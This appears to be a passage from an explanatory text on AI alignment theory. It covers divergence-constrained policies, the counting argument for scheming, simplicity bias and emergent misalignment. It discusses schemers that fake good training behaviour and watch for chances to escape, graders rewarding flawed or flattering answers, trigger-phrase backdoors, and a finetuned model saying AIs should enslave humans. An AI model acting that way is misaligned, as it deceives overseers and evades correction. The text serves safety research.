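To see why p is closest, let c be any other matching policy. The logarithm of p(y)/a(y) is a weighted sum of the test functions minus ln Z, so its average depends only on the measured statistics. That average is therefore the same under c as under p, where it equals D(p‖a). Since ln(c/a) = ln(c/p) + ln(p/a), averaging under c gives

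D(c‖a) = D(c‖p) + D(p‖a).

The term D(c‖p) is positive, so c is further from the base model than p is. The proof also works for many prompts if we average the divergence over them. Each prompt then has its own Z, but all prompts share the same λₖ.

Suppose a base model refuses 20% of requests, helps well with 72% and gives help that has a hidden flaw on 8%. The developer wants a refusal rate of 50% and measures nothing else. Multiplying the refusal probability by 4 turns the three numbers into 0.80, 0.72 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 1.6, gives 50% refusals, 45% good help and 5% flawed help.

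| Policy | Refuses | Helps well | Helps with a hidden flaw | Divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 72% | 8% | 0 |
| Closest match | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.223 |
| More flaws | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.245 |
| No flaws | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.276 |
| Only flawed help | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.374 |

The closest match produces fewer flawed answers only because it answers less often, and one in ten of its answers has the flaw, as before. The rule makes a policy that always gives flawed help look implausible, but it doesn't favour repairing the flaw. The policy with 10% flawed answers is closer to the base model than the one with none.

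In general, if two responses to a prompt have the same values on every measured test function, their relative odds stay the same as in the base model. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) gives the example of adjusting a biography-writing model to write only about scientists, half of them women. The matching policy closest to the base model would keep whatever mix of nationalities the base model had in its biographies of female scientists.

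Reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty maximises the average reward r minus β times the divergence. The optimal policy has the same form, a(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent result for a fixed limit on the divergence, and studies how to approximate the policy by sampling from the base model and scoring the responses.

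But the reward may depend on more than the published statistics. Suppose graders find flawed answers slightly more convincing and give them an extra reward of 0.69β. This doubles the odds of a flawed answer, so 18% of answers have the flaw instead of 10%. The refusal rate could still be 50%, so the change would not show up in it.

### The counting argument for scheming

A *schemer* is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, in pursuit of a goal beyond the training task. Such a model could match an honest one on every test it recognised as a test. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument that training would probably produce a schemer because more possible schemers than non-schemers would fit the training data. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well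 in training would serve nearly all of them.

Carlsmith doesn't think this count settles the matter, since training might favour non-schemers as a class. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a customer who prefers Mexican food will still choose a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument. Since there are many ways to end up with a schemer, he thinks we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

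Belrose and Pope put it at perhaps 0.1% or less. They object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems with four-digit numbers. More than 10^430,000,000 functions answer those 992 correctly, and almost all of them get nearly every other problem wrong, yet real networks learn to solve new ones.

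They blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give equal probability to all possibilities when we have no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A 2026 essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. We can't say which answer is right without knowing how the chord is chosen.

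### Counting settings of the weights

Evan Hubinger and others replied that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count settings of a network's weights, since training adjusts the weights. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them because they leave more of the network free to vary.

Suppose a network stores a program in 20 bits. A simple rule that fits the training data needs only 8 of them, so the other 12 can take any of 4,096 settings. Another 1,000 functions fit the data, but each needs all 20 bits, so each has only one setting. The simple rule therefore accounts for about 80% of the settings that fit, even though it is only one of 1,001 functions. If training is equally likely to reach any of these settings, it will usually produce the simple rule.

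In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes applies this reasoning to scheming. A program for an honest model has to specify the right goal, while a program for a schemer can let whatever happens to be in memory set the goal. On this view, counting schemers and arguing that they are simpler are two ways of making the same point.

Carlsmith roughly estimates that if a model already has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), picking one of them as its goal takes about 50 bits. Carlsmith considers this a trivial part of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. But if every setting of the weights is equally likely, a schemer that can leave those 50 bits unspecified has an advantage of about 10^15 to one.

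However, a schemer also needs extra machinery to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and to keep checking whether it could safely stop behaving well. If this machinery takes m bits, the ratio of schemers to honest models is 2^(50−m). With m = 60, honest models would outnumber schemers by about a thousand to one. Nobody knows m, and it might be small for a model that is already good at planning and deception. The calculation also assumes that the goal is a separate part of the network that can be swapped for another. Belrose and Pope reject this, regarding goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, which training shapes directly.

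The fact that networks generalise well doesn't settle the dispute either, because a schemer would also answer new test questions correctly and so is not an overfitted network. To rule out schemers, we need a property that training favours and they lack. Belrose and Pope suggest one: networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it sees subtle signs that it could escape. This argument is more direct than the one from overfitting, but modern language models can react strongly to small cues, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when peralice added one line about a benchmark.

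### How strongly do networks favour simple functions?

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) measures the preference for simplicity in small networks that compute yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so if 64 are used for training, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

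The researchers first set the networks' weights at random and recorded which functions the networks computed. For one common way of choosing the weights, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so each level of complexity was about equally likely. Once trained, these networks generalised well when the function they had to learn was simple.

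Mingard and colleagues then drew the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the networks usually computed one of those. After training, the networks generalised much worse on simple targets. Even an enormous preference for one kind of function can be too weak to outweigh the number of alternatives, and a preference for honest policies could be too weak for the same reason.

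Mingard and colleagues also cite evidence that gradient descent (the usual training method) finds a given function roughly as often as random sampling of weights that fit the data would. This supports estimating how likely training is to find a function by counting the weight settings that produce it. But the evidence comes from much smaller systems than today's language models, and they think recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably owes much to biases that the training method itself introduces.

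Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how much of the space of possible weights around a trained network gives nearly the same behaviour. This region was smaller for a poisoned image classifier than for an ordinary one, as we would expect if training tends to find networks with larger regions. The difference appeared even on ordinary training images, where the two classifiers behaved alike. The estimates are rough, and Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training real networks samples weights exactly in proportion to their initial probability and fit to the data.

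### When the simplest match is a bad one

A preference for simple functions helps only if the behaviour we want is simple in the same sense. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems are about classes of models. If a learner chooses from a limited enough class, its error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data from the same source. No theorem guarantees that an individual model will generalise well just because it has a short description or small weights.

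Researchers also disagree about which kind of simplicity matters. Mingard and colleagues use the compressed size of a list of the function's outputs as a stand-in for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Belrose would be shocked if training's preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. A model could be simple by one measure and complex by another, so an argument that schemers are simpler has to use the kind of simplicity that training favours.

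Even in an ordinary task, training can produce a simple rule that is wrong. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was trained on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Both policies got the same reward in training, and going right is arguably simpler. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to correct the behaviour.

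*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers a way to understand such cases by treating learning as a search for the shortest total description of a rule and its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of examples, while the intended rule takes 100 bits and is never wrong. If correcting each mistake takes 10 bits, the shortcut takes 10 + 0.5n bits in total for n examples. Its total is shorter when there are fewer than 180 examples, so learning favours the shortcut even though the data contradict it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises a similar concern that a simpler solution may be less aligned even when the training data single out the aligned behaviour.

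If the shortcut is never wrong on the training data, more data of the same kind won't help, because the shortcut will still take 90 fewer bits to describe. The developer then needs examples where the two rules differ, like the episodes with the moved coin.

A preference for simple rules can also help the developer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that a pre-trained model that has learned the relevant concepts well may not pick up some errors in human feedback, because reproducing them would require a more complex rule. It cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of its mistakes. The conjecture seems most plausible for scattered errors. If graders consistently reward flattery, a rule that includes flattery may fit their feedback better than any equally simple rule without it.

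### Narrow training with broad effects

If training always chose the closest matching policy, a requirement on only one kind of prompt would leave the responses to all other prompts unchanged, because the test functions would be zero on those prompts and the exponential weight would be 1. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing them for one task can affect its behaviour on others.

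In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

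The effect depended on more than the code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. Measuring how often a model writes insecure code on request would therefore not show whether it had also become misaligned elsewhere. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model showed broader misalignment only when the phrase was present, so general safety tests without the phrase would have missed it.

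In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training spreads the bad behaviour beyond the task. They showed that a model can learn to behave badly only on the task if training also penalises divergence from the original model on other topics. Without that penalty, training tended to find the general solution, which was more efficient and more stable. In this case, the easiest policy to learn was worse than another that also fitted the training data.

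Training can also weaken good behaviour. *You Are What You Eat* cites research showing that further training easily undoes current safety training. A developer who adapts a model for one task should therefore repeat the general safety tests afterwards, even if the new training data seem unrelated to safety.
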